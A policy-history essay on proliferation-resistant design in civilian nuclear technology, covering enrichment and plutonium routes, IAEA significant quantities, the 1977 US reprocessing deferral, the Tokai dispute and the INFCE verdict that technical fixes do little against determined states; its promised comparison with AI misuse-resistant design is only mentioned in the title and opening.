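# Proliferation-resistant design in civilian nuclear technology and misuse-resistant design in AI

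## How civilian nuclear technology can supply weapons material

Civilian nuclear technology consists of the reactors, fuels and fuel plants that countries use to generate electricity, produce medical isotopes and do research. It shares its raw materials and some of its machinery with nuclear weapons programmes. A weapon needs highly enriched uranium, plutonium or one of a few rarer materials, and civilian plants can make them. Governments have mostly dealt with this through treaties, inspections, guards and export rules. Since the 1970s they have also paid engineers to redesign civilian reactors and fuel plants so that they are poor sources of weapons material. Some AI developers now attempt something comparable with models that anyone can download and alter.

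NERAC, an advisory committee to the US Department of Energy (DOE), found in *Technological Opportunities to Increase the Proliferation Resistance of Global Civilian Nuclear Power* (2001) that states seeking weapons have generally preferred to set up a dedicated military programme rather than divert material from plants under international inspection. The military route would remain open even if civilian reactors were perfectly proliferation-resistant. NERAC expected the choice of civilian technology to have only a modest effect on the overall rate of proliferation. Still, some states used a nominally civilian programme as a pretext for buying technology, and some drew materials, equipment or trained people from it.

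### Enriched uranium

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (a form of an element with a particular atomic mass) that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors. Most power reactors need a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium contains. Enrichment plants raise that share by separating the two isotopes, today usually in long chains of centrifuges.

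Low-enriched uranium (LEU) contains less than 20% uranium-235, and highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20% or more. LEU enriched to between 5% and 20% is called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). Ordinary power reactors use fuel enriched to less than about 5%, while converted research reactors and many new designs use HALEU. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to verify that civilian material stays in civilian use. Its 2022 Safeguards Glossary classes HEU as direct-use material, meaning that a state could make a nuclear explosive from it without further enrichment, and LEU as indirect-use material. The 20% line is a convention dating from 1954, and uranium's properties do not change abruptly at that level.

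One of the two links between civilian industry and this route is the enrichment plant, because the technology that makes LEU for power stations can also make HEU. In 2001, NERAC counted enrichment plants in ten countries. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan also spread enrichment know-how outside official channels. Pilat (2009), in *Proliferation Resistance*, notes that clandestine centrifuge plants are difficult to detect.

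Weapons material can also come from existing stocks of highly enriched uranium, which in the civilian world are mostly at research reactors and the factories that make their fuel. The National Academies, in *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016), put the civilian stock at slightly more than 60 tons. Military stocks were twenty times as large, but civilian sites often protect their material less well.

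### Plutonium

Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, but reactors produce it. When a uranium-238 nucleus in the fuel captures a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 through two radioactive decays. Any reactor with uranium-238 in its fuel therefore produces some plutonium, whether or not the operator wants it. Thorium similarly turns into uranium-233, which the IAEA also treats as direct-use material.

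Spent fuel holds this plutonium mixed with leftover uranium and fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms. Reprocessing chemically recovers the plutonium and uranium. The standard method, PUREX, produces pure separated plutonium. Some countries blend the plutonium with uranium into mixed oxide fuel (MOX) and put it back into reactors, which is called a closed fuel cycle. In a once-through cycle, the operator stores the fuel after one use and eventually disposes of it, so the plutonium stays inside the spent fuel.

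Civilian plutonium could therefore reach a weapons programme mainly through reprocessing plants, along with plutonium stores and MOX factories. Governments declassified the basic chemistry of reprocessing long ago. Only a few industrialised countries reprocess on a commercial scale, but NERAC reported that civilian stockpiles held more than 200 tons of separated plutonium by 2001 and were still growing.

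The two routes trade off within a single reactor, because lowering the fuel's enrichment makes the uranium less useful for weapons but increases the reactor's plutonium output. The National Academies compare two 40-megawatt research reactors. The one that burns natural uranium uses fresh fuel of very little concern, but it makes about 8 kg of plutonium a year. The one that burns HEU enriched to more than 90% makes less than 100 grams of plutonium a year, but it needs about 30 kg of fresh HEU delivered annually.

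### How much material counts

The IAEA plans its inspections using the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses in processing, and the IAEA warns against confusing it with a critical mass. The IAEA also estimates conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal components.

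| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU as metal | 8 kg of plutonium; 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium or HEU in pure compounds, or in fresh MOX | as above | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel | as above | 1 to 3 months |
| LEU and natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3 to 12 months |

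These times assume that all the conversion plants exist, the staff have tested the processes, and every non-nuclear part of the device is ready. A state starting from nothing would take far longer. Much of proliferation-resistant design consists of moving civilian material down this table, from forms that can be converted in days to forms that take months, so that other countries have more time to respond.

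The civilian stock of separated plutonium in 2001 amounted to well over 20,000 significant quantities. Of the two 40-megawatt reactors, one produces roughly one significant quantity of plutonium a year, and the other uses roughly one significant quantity of HEU a year as fuel.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to the common reading of these figures as the minimum needed for a weapon. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8 kg. Moore calculates that adopting the lower figure would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often. Because the agency is short of money, its member states find any change politically charged. If a state could build a weapon with less than a significant quantity, inspectors could miss the diversion of enough material for one. The figures are still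 useful for comparing materials, but they are a poor guide to how much material is safe.

### Atoms for Peace

Much of the HEU in civilian hands originated in the US Atoms for Peace programme, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 and Congress authorised in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The United States supplied other countries with research reactors and their fuel in return for a promise to forgo nuclear weapons, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Recovery of Highly Enriched Uranium Provided to Foreign Countries* (2004).

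At first the exported fuel was enriched to less than 20%, the level the United States offered at the Geneva conference of 1955. From 1958 the United States also exported highly enriched uranium (HEU), mostly enriched to 93%, because operators wanted better reactor performance. American officials also thought these exports could help non-proliferation, since a country with a reliable supplier of HEU has less reason to build its own enrichment plant. The Soviet Union supplied its clients with fuel enriched to as much as 80%.

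The number of countries that received the American material depends on what one counts. In *Obstacles to U.S. Ability to Control and Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad* (1982), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the United States had supplied more than 16,000 kg of HEU to 43 countries since 1954, but called the government's tracking system incomplete and inaccurate. Some reference works give 41 recipients, which matches a later programme for taking fuel back. According to *Status of the DOE's foreign research reactor spent nuclear fuel acceptance program*, the Department of Energy agreed in May 1996 to accept spent fuel from research reactors in up to 41 countries. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004) reports that the United States had sent HEU to 34 of them and only LEU to the other 7. So 41 is right for American research reactor fuel of any kind but too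 high for HEU, at least on the department's own list. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Current Disposition of Highly Enriched Uranium Exports* (2014), as summarised by Breaking Energy, counted 35 recipients of HEU, close to the department's 34.

The quantities are also uncertain. The commission arrived at about 22,600 kg but could not reconcile its records for some 1,600 kg of that. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) cites a DOE figure of 25,600 kg. GAO recalled in 2011 that when Congress asked in 1992 where the exported HEU was, agencies could verify the location of only 1,160 kg of an estimated 17,500 kg. The United States thus knew little about its material after shipping it, but this is not evidence that the rest was stolen. Officials had told GAO in 1982 that most of the HEU abroad was already irradiated and that most of it had gone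 to close allies or members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Four threats

Whether a barrier helps depends on who wants the material and how they plan to get it. Analysts distinguish four threats, three of which come from the state that hosts the plant.

Diversion is the secret removal of nuclear material that a state has declared to inspectors. The state may take the material all at once or in small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over months, and it may falsify its records or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies. Reactors are comparatively easy to check because inspectors can count the assemblies. In a reprocessing plant, the material flows as a liquid and some of it sticks in the pipes, so a state could try to divert it gradually, in amounts small enough to fall within the measurement error.

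In misuse, a state uses a declared plant for an undeclared purpose without diverting declared material. It might make HEU in an enrichment plant meant to make LEU, or irradiate unrecorded uranium in a reactor. A state can also combine these methods. In one example from the IAEA, a state diverts spent fuel, reprocesses it at a declared plant without declaring the activity, and converts the product to metal at a secret site.

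In a breakout, a state openly violates or leaves its non-proliferation obligations and rushes to get weapons material before anyone can stop it. *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Evaluation Methodology Development and Applications* (Bari, Peterson and colleagues, 2009) treats breakout as a variation on diversion and misuse, because the state still uses the same materials and plants. Detection then matters much less than how many weeks the technology delays the state and what other governments do in that time, although the paper's method leaves out foreign policy.

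In a theft, a non-state group, perhaps helped by an insider, has to get past guards, carry the material away and process it without the support of a national industry. Fresh fuel is easier to handle and steal than spent fuel because it is less radioactive. GAO noted in 2004 that the Department of Energy had for this reason given priority to retrieving unused HEU fuel.

### Barriers in the material and barriers in institutions

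The radiation from a spent fuel assembly is a much stronger barrier to thieves than to the state that owns the reactor. It endangers anyone who tries to carry the assembly off without heavy shielding, and extracting the plutonium requires a shielded chemical plant with remote handling. These obstacles are probably enough to deter most terrorist groups. The state already has the cranes, casks and trained crews, and it can build a reprocessing line if it does not have one. Pilat writes that states will in most cases have the means to process the material and remove any barrier. The IAEA estimates that a fully prepared state needs one to three months to make weapon components from irradiated fuel, and one to three weeks from pure plutonium compounds. The radiation therefore delays such a state by a few months at most. It may even make diversion slightly easier, because strong radiation interferes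 with inspectors' measurements.

The field distinguishes proliferation resistance from physical protection. Bari and colleagues, working for the Generation IV International Forum, a group of countries jointly developing new reactor types, define proliferation resistance as the characteristic of a nuclear system that impedes diversion, undeclared production or misuse by the host state. Physical protection is the characteristic that impedes theft and sabotage by anyone else, so a fuel that is hard to steal is not necessarily proliferation-resistant. The Forum scores a design's proliferation resistance on six measures, including technical difficulty and the probability of detection.

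Barriers to proliferation can also be divided into intrinsic and institutional ones. An intrinsic barrier is part of the material or the design, such as radiation, dilution, or a reactor core that stays sealed for years. An institutional barrier (often called "extrinsic" in the technical literature) depends on people and rules, such as inspections, guards, treaties and supply conditions. The categories overlap somewhat. For example, the IAEA counts design features that make inspections easier as intrinsic, although they have no effect unless inspections take place.

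Institutional barriers such as inspections have known weaknesses. GAO found in 1982 that the IAEA was carrying out only half of its planned routine inspection effort, and that inspectors visited some research reactors with HEU less than once a year. Governments can also expel inspectors. Intrinsic barriers are attractive because they don't require a budget for inspectors or the host's continuing consent.

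In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report, the first American plan for international control of atomic energy, rejected a system that relied on inspection alone. It placed some hope in "denaturing", which meant adding something to uranium or plutonium that would make it unsuitable for explosives but leave it fit for reactors. The report acknowledged that a country could reverse the process but said this would take a large effort and considerable skill. Pilat wrote in 2009 that the same hope had returned repeatedly "with little practical consequence". In his view, no measure can physically prevent a state from acquiring weapons once it has decided to. Technology can make the task harder, slower and more expensive, especially for a state that is not technically advanced.

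This also makes such measures awkward to negotiate. Advanced states can argue that the barriers are irrelevant to them, and less advanced states can then complain that the rules single them out.

NERAC was more hopeful about research but agreed that resistance is a matter of degree and that institutions remain an essential, perhaps dominant, part of the defence. It remains unclear how much of the protection engineers can build into the technology itself, which of the four threats it would protect against, and how long it would last before a determined owner worked around it.

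## The 1977 American deferral of reprocessing and the response of other states

In 1977 the United States deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and tried to persuade other countries to do the same. American officials wanted civilian plutonium to stay inside spent fuel, and they hoped a pause would give engineers time to find fuel cycles that did not separate it. Britain, France, Japan and the Soviet Union continued with reprocessing. South Korea and Taiwan gave it up, but they had agreed to do so before the American decision.

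### From the Indian test to the Carter policy

Until the mid-1970s, American planners treated reprocessing as a normal step in nuclear power. They expected uranium to run short and planned to move to breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume but depend on reprocessing plants to recover it. In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

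The change of policy took more than two years. In mid-1976 Scowcroft and Cannon (1976), advisers to President Ford, still recommended starting work on a federal programme to provide reprocessing in the United States. But on 28 October, five days before the presidential election, Ford (1976) reversed course, announcing in *Statement on Nuclear Policy* that the country should no longer regard reprocessing as "a necessary and inevitable step". He delayed its commercial use, asked all suppliers to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment plants for at least three years, and offered a reliable fuel supply to countries that did without such plants. He also conceded that American firms now supplied less than half of the world's reactor exports, so no single nation could hope to control the spread of reprocessing alone.

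On 7 April 1977, President Carter made the deferral indefinite (Carter 1977, *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review*). A large reprocessing plant under construction at Barnwell, South Carolina, would get neither federal money nor encouragement. Carter also postponed the commercial use of breeder reactors, kept the embargo on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology, and promised to expand American enrichment so that other countries could count on buying fuel.

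The nuclear engineer A. David Rossin, a critic of the policy, compared Ford's and Carter's statements in an essay for PBS. He thought Ford had left himself room to open Barnwell once the licensing and safeguards questions were settled, while Carter opposed reprocessing worldwide and meant to set an example. Carter's demands on other countries were more limited. According to the newspaper report *America moves to limit nuclear fuel*, he said he had no desire to stop countries that already had plants, such as France and Germany, from using them, and would only urge them not to sell plants to others.

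Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018) show that State Department officials believed the American domestic programme, more than anything else, would signal to other governments that they had no economic need to reprocess. If the United States ran its reactors on once-through fuel, other governments would find it harder to argue that they needed plutonium to generate electricity. Fuel guarantees would address the remaining worry that a supplier might cut them off.

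Carter noted that the United States had plenty of coal, while many countries saw nuclear power as their only way to depend less on foreign oil. Even a successful American nuclear industry without reprocessing would therefore have been poor evidence that Japan could manage without it.

The United States also set an incomplete example. Carter wanted to cancel the Clinch River breeder, a demonstration reactor in Tennessee designed to run on plutonium, but Congress kept funding it until 1983. For most of that time, the United States was asking other states to hold back on plutonium.

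Congress strengthened the supply conditions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 called for the government to renegotiate its existing nuclear agreements, and it prohibited other countries from reprocessing American-supplied fuel without American approval. The Department of Energy's *First Annual Report on Nuclear Non-Proliferation* (1979) reported negotiations or preliminary talks with sixteen countries by the end of 1978. The fuel guarantees progressed more slowly. The department did not expect substantial production from the new enrichment plant in Ohio until 1988, and it was still exploring an international fuel bank.

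President Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981, but no commercial reprocessing followed and Barnwell never opened.

### Why other states carried on

Governments most often cited energy security, and they had some grounds for it. Ford had admitted that American enrichment plants were fully booked from mid-1974 and could accept no new orders. After the 1973 oil crisis, a country could reasonably doubt an American promise of reliable fuel. France and West Germany were also far more optimistic than the Carter administration about breeder reactors, and less worried about plutonium.

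Britain and France had money at stake too. They planned to sell reprocessing to foreign utilities at high prices and to finance new plants largely from those contracts. Japan alone had to cover 27% of the construction costs of the new European plants and had already paid 5%. If the United States stopped Japan from shipping American-origin fuel to these plants, they would lose much of their business.

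The Soviet Union had its own uranium, enrichment plants and breeder programme. American supply conditions gave Washington no hold over it.

The 1978 Act increased resentment of American control because it applied new conditions to fuel that customers had bought under older agreements. Ryukichi Imai, a leading figure in the Japanese nuclear industry, complained that the United States could no longer "impose upon the world its version of truth" but could cause enormous disturbance by trying.

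Batista, Van Doren and colleagues debated the question at a conference in Bonn (*Reconciling Energy Needs and Non-Proliferation*, 1979). Paulo Nogueira Batista of Brazil described a bargain that kept changing. In the late 1950s states without nuclear weapons had accepted safeguards, and in the late 1960s they had renounced the weapons in return for full access to civilian technology. Now, he said, the weapon states were withdrawing that access while making more military plutonium of their own. His complaint is weaker coming from Brazil, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but treaty members such as Japan made much the same point. He also argued that breeders could extract 60 to 70 times as much energy from uranium.

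Charles Van Doren of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied, in effect, that none of this required reprocessing yet. Existing reactors could run for their whole lives without recycled plutonium, and he considered the economic gain from using it in them marginal at best. Stored spent fuel would remain available if uranium became scarce, and it would be easier to reprocess later because its radioactivity falls with time. Separating plutonium before breeder reactors needed it would mean paying heavily for an uncertain benefit and creating a stockpile that someone could steal or seize. This is a strong argument for waiting if the fuel supply is reliable in the meantime, which the other side doubted.

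### The Tokai dispute

Japan was completing a pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai-mura when Carter took office. The State Department's *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*, a briefing paper from November 1980, acknowledges that the American government had urged Japan to build it in the late 1960s. Japan got 75% of its energy from Middle Eastern oil states. But the fuel it wanted to reprocess had come from the United States, and the two countries' nuclear agreement required them to determine jointly that safeguards at the plant would be effective.

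Prime Minister Fukuda publicly called the issue a matter of life and death. Ambassador Mike Mansfield warned Carter that stopping the Tokai plant would damage relations and pressed for a quick compromise, according to the Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003).

In the summer of 1977 American and Japanese experts examined fourteen ways of running Tokai differently. Most aimed to avoid pure plutonium, either by leaving it mixed with uranium, which the negotiators called coprocessing, or by also keeping the product highly radioactive. Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977), in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility*, reported that none of the alternatives was a foolproof technical answer to diversion. They ruled out the radioactive products because of the cost and delay, and narrowed the choice to three options:

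- Japan would run the plant conventionally on a limited amount of fuel while the IAEA tested better safeguards there, for about $15 million extra.
- Japan would start conventionally on a limited amount of fuel and then carry out a major coprocessing experiment, for as much as $380 million.
- Japan would modify the plant before opening it and use American fuel only for coprocessing, for as much as $400 million.

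The modified plant came closest to Carter's policy. Smith and colleagues expected Japan to reject it as discriminatory, because Washington was not requiring the Europeans to coprocess and the United States had never coprocessed fuel itself. They recommended starting with conventional reprocessing and experimenting with coprocessing later, and Carter agreed.

The final agreement of September 1977 was looser still. It allowed Japan to reprocess 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel and to postpone its decision on coprocessing for two years. In return, Japan delayed a plant for converting plutonium into oxide, on which it had already spent $5 million, and agreed to make no major moves towards a much larger reprocessing plant for the time being. *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan* adds that Japan would store the separated plutonium for an initial two years and accepted that recycling it in ordinary reactors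 was premature.

By November 1980 Japan had reprocessed about 79 tonnes and wanted relief from the limit. It had also formed a consortium for the larger plant, and its officials stressed how hard it would be to convert Tokai to coprocessing. The State Department was considering allowing another 99 tonnes. In 1987 the Reagan administration negotiated a new agreement that gave Japan advance consent to reprocess, so it no longer had to ask each time.

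The United States thus won a few years' delay and some limits on how Japan used its plutonium, but it did not change Japan's plans. The compromise also weakened later American objections. Gerard Smith, who had negotiated it, argued in 1980 that a second plant would set no precedent because Japan could already separate plutonium at Tokai.

### Who reprocesses today

France and Russia reprocess power-reactor fuel commercially. France reprocesses more than 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year, according to Joule Post's *Can Nuclear Waste Be Recycled* (2026). India reprocesses fuel for its breeder programme, and China has a small plant and is building larger ones. Britain closed its last reprocessing plant in 2022. Japan's larger plant, at Rokkasho, has been delayed many times and missed a planned start in 2018.

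The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that there were about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium worldwide, military and civilian, at the beginning of 2025. *Pu und HEU in Deu*, a personal blog by sopkre, puts the civilian share at roughly 315 tonnes.

Official declarations make that figure of about 315 tonnes plausible. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) lists 140.9 tonnes of plutonium in Britain, including 24.1 tonnes that belong to other countries, and 66.1 tonnes owned by Russia. Together these come to 207 tonnes, without France's large stock. China has not reported since its declaration for 2016. If the figure is right, the world total equals nearly 40,000 significant quantities and has grown by perhaps half since NERAC counted more than 200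 tonnes in 2001.

### Example, pressure and cost

Carter's policy was meant to prevent a large plutonium surplus, and these numbers are the main evidence that it failed. In 1980 Gerald Oplinger of Carter's National Security Council staff warned, roughly correctly, that the planned European and Japanese plants would produce a surplus of several hundred tonnes by 2000, far more than breeder research could use.

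Defenders of the deferral can point to the reprocessing plants that suppliers never delivered. In his PBS essay, Rossin also describes American pressure on French and German deals with Pakistan, South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil. France pulled out of its contract with Pakistan in 1978. West Germany kept its agreement with Brazil, but Brazil never built the commercial reprocessing plant.

The dates make it hard to credit the American example for much of this. Ford welcomed the South Korean and Taiwanese decisions in October 1976, before the United States had given up on Barnwell, and the main supplier countries had been meeting in London since April 1975 to tighten their export rules. Diplomatic pressure explains these cases better. The example may still have made that pressure easier to defend, since officials at Tokai worried about demanding something the United States did not do itself, but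 I would not claim more than that on this evidence.

American officials disagreed about how much pressure they could have applied to their allies. Smith thought that Washington's influence over nuclear trade was shrinking and that obstructing Japan would do major damage for little benefit. Oplinger answered that the United States controlled more than half of the spent fuel available to the new British and French plants, and virtually all of the fuel for the Japanese one. Strict use of American consent rights over that fuel would have made the plants doubtful investments. The Carter administration relied on example and mild pressure instead, so it is unknown how allies would have responded to a harder line.

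In the long run, cost did more to limit reprocessing than the American deferral did. American companies did not reprocess fuel even after Reagan lifted the ban. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Recycling Has Reached a Prime Moment* attributes this to decades of low uranium prices, along with proliferation worries and a volatile national policy that made investment risky. West Germany abandoned its unfinished plant at Wackersdorf in 1989. Japan's Monju breeder ran for only 250 days in more than twenty years before the government decided to scrap it.

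Carter's officials were therefore largely right about the economics. A Japanese research institute had concluded by 1980 that Japan did not need its second plant. But most governments changed course only after their own projects had produced disappointing results, and by then they had separated the plutonium. In 1976 Ford counted more than 30 nations that had or planned nuclear power plants, and only a handful reprocess today. It is impossible to say how many of the others would have started without American opposition, because the high costs would have discouraged them anyway.

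### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The United States is now moving back towards reprocessing. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Department of Energy to recommend a national policy on spent fuel that would consider reprocessing and recycling. In January 2026 the department proposed "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", where willing states would host enrichment, fuel manufacture, recycling and waste disposal. Utah, South Carolina, Tennessee and Washington have expressed interest.

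Other steps followed in 2026. Northey and Camacho (2026), in *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan*, reported that the White House wanted Congress to let the Department of Energy partner with states willing to store spent fuel. nuclear-news' *Newcleo Takes Key Step Towards MOX Fuel Manufacturing Facility In US* (2026) describes the French-based company's first regulatory filing for an American mixed oxide fuel plant. The department is also negotiating with companies that would turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel (Department of Energy, 2026). None of these steps has produced an operating commercial reprocessing plant.

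The Energy Innovation Reform Project, a think tank, made the fullest recent case for recycling in an April 2026 assessment summarised by Power Magazine. It argues that the old obstacles of cost, waste and proliferation risk have eased enough to justify a national commitment, and that recycling would reduce the burden of waste and improve energy security. It also asks for federal financing guarantees and service contracts, which suggests that private investors are not yet convinced. One of the assessment's three authors directs fuel cycle technology at Oklo, a reactor company designing a recycling plant in Tennessee.

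Supporters of reprocessing often say that spent fuel retains more than 90% of its energy. The Breakthrough Institute's *Two Steps Forward for Nuclear Fuel* (2026) points out that this claim depends partly on using the plutonium more than once. That requires fast reactors, which can burn plutonium that ordinary reactors use poorly, and the United States has no fast power reactor in service.

A reprocessing plant the size of the French one would be too small to stop the American backlog of spent fuel from growing, which weakens the waste argument for reprocessing. At full capacity it could process 1,700 tonnes a year, while American reactors discharge about 2,000 tonnes a year, on top of some 95,000 tonnes in storage. Clements (2024), who directs the campaign group SRS Watch, considers the financial and technical obstacles insurmountable.

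Precedent is also a concern, as it was for American officials throughout the Tokai talks. South Korea's existing agreements with Washington do not allow it to reprocess, and by 2017 its government was asking why Japan could. If the United States resumed reprocessing, South Korea could cite that example too.

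## The international evaluation of 1977 to 1980 and its verdict on technical fixes

When President Carter deferred reprocessing in April 1977, he also proposed an international study of fuel cycles that would be harder to misuse. This became the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), which ran from October 1977 to February 1980. Its participants concluded that technical changes could help a great deal in preventing theft but only a little in preventing misuse by governments.

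### How the evaluation worked

Forty countries attended the organising conference in Washington. By the end, 66 countries and five international organisations were taking part, according to *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation* by Skjoldebrand, who coordinated the IAEA's technical contribution. The working groups held 134 meetings, and the IAEA reproduced some 25,000 pages of material for them and for the final conference.

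Eight groups covered uranium supply, enrichment, assurances of supply, reprocessing, fast breeders, spent fuel, waste, and advanced reactors and fuel cycles. Countries volunteered to chair them. Japan and Britain chaired the group on reprocessing, and Belgium, Italy and the Soviet Union chaired the one on breeders. The United States, South Korea and Romania chaired the group on advanced reactors and fuel cycles. Countries with plutonium programmes therefore led much of the work on plutonium. The 22 co-chairmen formed a coordinating committee under an American, Abram Chayes, which wrote the overall summary.

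The Washington conference defined INFCE as a technical and analytical study and ruled out negotiation. Governments would receive the results but would not be bound by them, and under the terms of reference the study would not jeopardise any country's existing fuel cycle policy. A government could therefore join without risking its own plans, which probably helps explain the large attendance. The same terms meant that the groups could not tell any country to stop reprocessing, and their final reports made no policy recommendations.

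### The fixes on the table

Conventional reprocessing removes the fission products from spent fuel. Physics Today (1978) called their radioactivity the greatest technical barrier to diverting civilian plutonium into weapons. Engineers in the late 1970s looked for ways to keep some barrier in place after reprocessing, or to use a different fuel.

Co-processing keeps the plutonium mixed with uranium, and American and Japanese experts had already studied it for the Tokai plant. Anyone who takes the product has to carry off more material and then separate out the plutonium chemically. But a state with competent chemists could do that separation, and without fission products the mixture is not radioactive enough to stop a thief. In *Reprocessing and Fuel Fabrication Systems*, Field and Tooper judged that co-processing offered only limited resistance to diversion, as did "spiking", which means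 deliberately making the product highly radioactive.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the American electricity industry, developed the CIVEX proposal with British partners. A CIVEX plant would leave uranium and some fission products mixed with the plutonium in the fuel. The Heritage Foundation's *CIVEX Fuel Cycle* (1978), an advocacy paper, describes a mixture of about four parts uranium to one part plutonium, so radioactive that the plant would need at least four feet of concrete shielding. Breeder reactors can tolerate the fission products much better than ordinary reactors.

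*Technology of Nuclear Fuel Cycles Pertinent to Material Diversion* (Starr, Cohen and colleagues, 1978) set out EPRI's criteria for the CIVEX process. No pure weapons material would exist anywhere in the plant. Purifying the product would be about as complex and slow as starting from stored spent fuel, and converting the plant would not be the most attractive way to do it. If CIVEX met these criteria, reprocessing would bring a country no closer to a weapon than its spent fuel already had. *Civex*, published in EPRI's own journal, called the process "diversion-proof".

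Sharafi (1980), in *CIVEX Reprocessing Technique, Assessment of Technology and Institutional Problems*, tested this claim with calculations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Changing the flow rates in the plant's extraction column would not produce clean plutonium, which supports EPRI, but it could reduce the product's radiation enough that simple shielding would make it tolerable to handle. The plant would also need new measurement systems to account for its material properly. Sharafi concluded that CIVEX would help against subnational groups but would have only minor effects on proliferation.

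By 1982 EPRI was sponsoring a different plant. In *SAFAR*, Jaech, Nilson and colleagues (1982) went back to a modified PUREX and relied partly on remote operation and a fuel factory on the same site. They claimed "a high level of resistance to diversion", which is more modest than "diversion-proof".

Reactors turn thorium into uranium-233, which can be "denatured" by mixing it with enough uranium-238 to make the fuel unsuitable for direct use in weapons. Chemical processing cannot separate the two because they are isotopes of the same element. The idea of denaturing dates from 1946. Oak Ridge National Laboratory considered making the uranium-233 at secure sites and sending only denatured fuel to reactors elsewhere.

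Starr and colleagues calculated that denatured thorium would produce about a fifth as much chemically separable weapons material as the uranium-plutonium cycle. Some would remain because part of the added uranium-238 turns into plutonium in the reactor. The denatured uranium would also need relatively little further enrichment to reach weapons quality, and the fuel made little sense without a more complex form of reprocessing that nobody had yet developed. These objections are valid even though EPRI favoured breeders and so had a reason to be hard on thorium.

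A fourth approach changed the plant rather than the fuel. Battelle Pacific Northwest Labs' *Proliferation resistance design of a plutonium cycle* covers "use-denial" in an international fuel centre, meaning features that would keep a host government from using the plant after seizing it. Battelle estimated that the extra design and equipment would each add less than 2% to the cost. It claimed only that use-denial could give other countries time to respond. How readily governments would accept the more active versions depended heavily on their concern for sovereignty.

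### The American study

The US Department of Energy ran its own study, the Nonproliferation Alternative Systems Assessment Program (NASAP), to support the American side in INFCE and to assess the options at home. According to *Nonproliferation alternative systems assessment program* (1978), the program concentrated on the once-through cycle in ordinary reactors but also looked at breeders, molten salt reactors and fusion-fission hybrids. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Proliferation and Civilian Nuclear Power* (1980) presents the results in nine volumes.

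NASAP concluded that the once-through cycle, in which ordinary reactors' spent fuel is stored rather than recycled, was more proliferation-resistant than any cycle involving highly enriched uranium or pure plutonium. No stage of the once-through cycle contained material directly usable in weapons. Recycling was vulnerable to a wide range of threats, but only the most sophisticated could succeed against once-through fuel. The department therefore favoured the fuel cycle that American utilities were already using.

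### The verdict

*Summary of INFCE Overview Report* (Hanrahan, 1980) described INFCE's conclusions to the members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It reported that technical measures had "a powerful influence on reducing the risk of theft, but only a limited influence" on the risk of proliferation, by which INFCE meant a country carrying out a decision to build nuclear weapons. It also reported that safeguards were more important than technical measures, and that institutional measures potentially were too.

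The European Commission's *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980) goes further and ranks all three kinds of measure by importance and effectiveness:

1. Institutional measures, such as international storage of plutonium, international management of spent fuel, and a limited number of sensitive plants, under multinational arrangements where possible.
2. Better safeguards.
3. Technical measures, such as less enriched fuel for research reactors, processes that avoid pure weapons-usable material, and physical barriers.

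The Commission also reported that no fuel cycle was free of risk and that none was inherently incompatible with non-proliferation. The risks depended on circumstances, most of which could change, so comparing fuel cycles in the abstract made no sense. A government's decision to acquire weapons was essentially political, and civilian nuclear power was neither the easiest nor the cheapest way to make weapons.

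### How well the verdict holds up

INFCE's reports were consensus documents. The working groups presented them without dissent, but the final communiqué warned that not every member agreed with every word. Governments with opposite policies were unlikely to agree on a text saying that one of them had chosen badly. They could all accept that no cycle is free of risk, but that conclusion leaves open how much the risk differs between cycles.

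The European Commission also had an interest in the outcome. It wrote that INFCE had by and large confirmed the Community's policy of keeping open the option of recycling plutonium, which required reprocessing, and that the American attempt to find radically new fuel cycles was unlikely to produce the hoped-for results. Hanrahan's summary does not include an equivalent of the last point, so it is probably the Commission's own interpretation.

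INFCE's low ranking of technical measures is more trustworthy. Hanrahan, who wrote to correct people who used INFCE to promote reprocessing, also reported that safeguards mattered more than technical measures. Carter's negotiators would have welcomed a technical answer at Tokai but did not find one. Starr and colleagues, who were promoting CIVEX, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that alternative fuel cycles could "only assist institutional barriers". Together with Sharafi's separate assessment, these accounts make a good case that technical fixes do little against a determined state.

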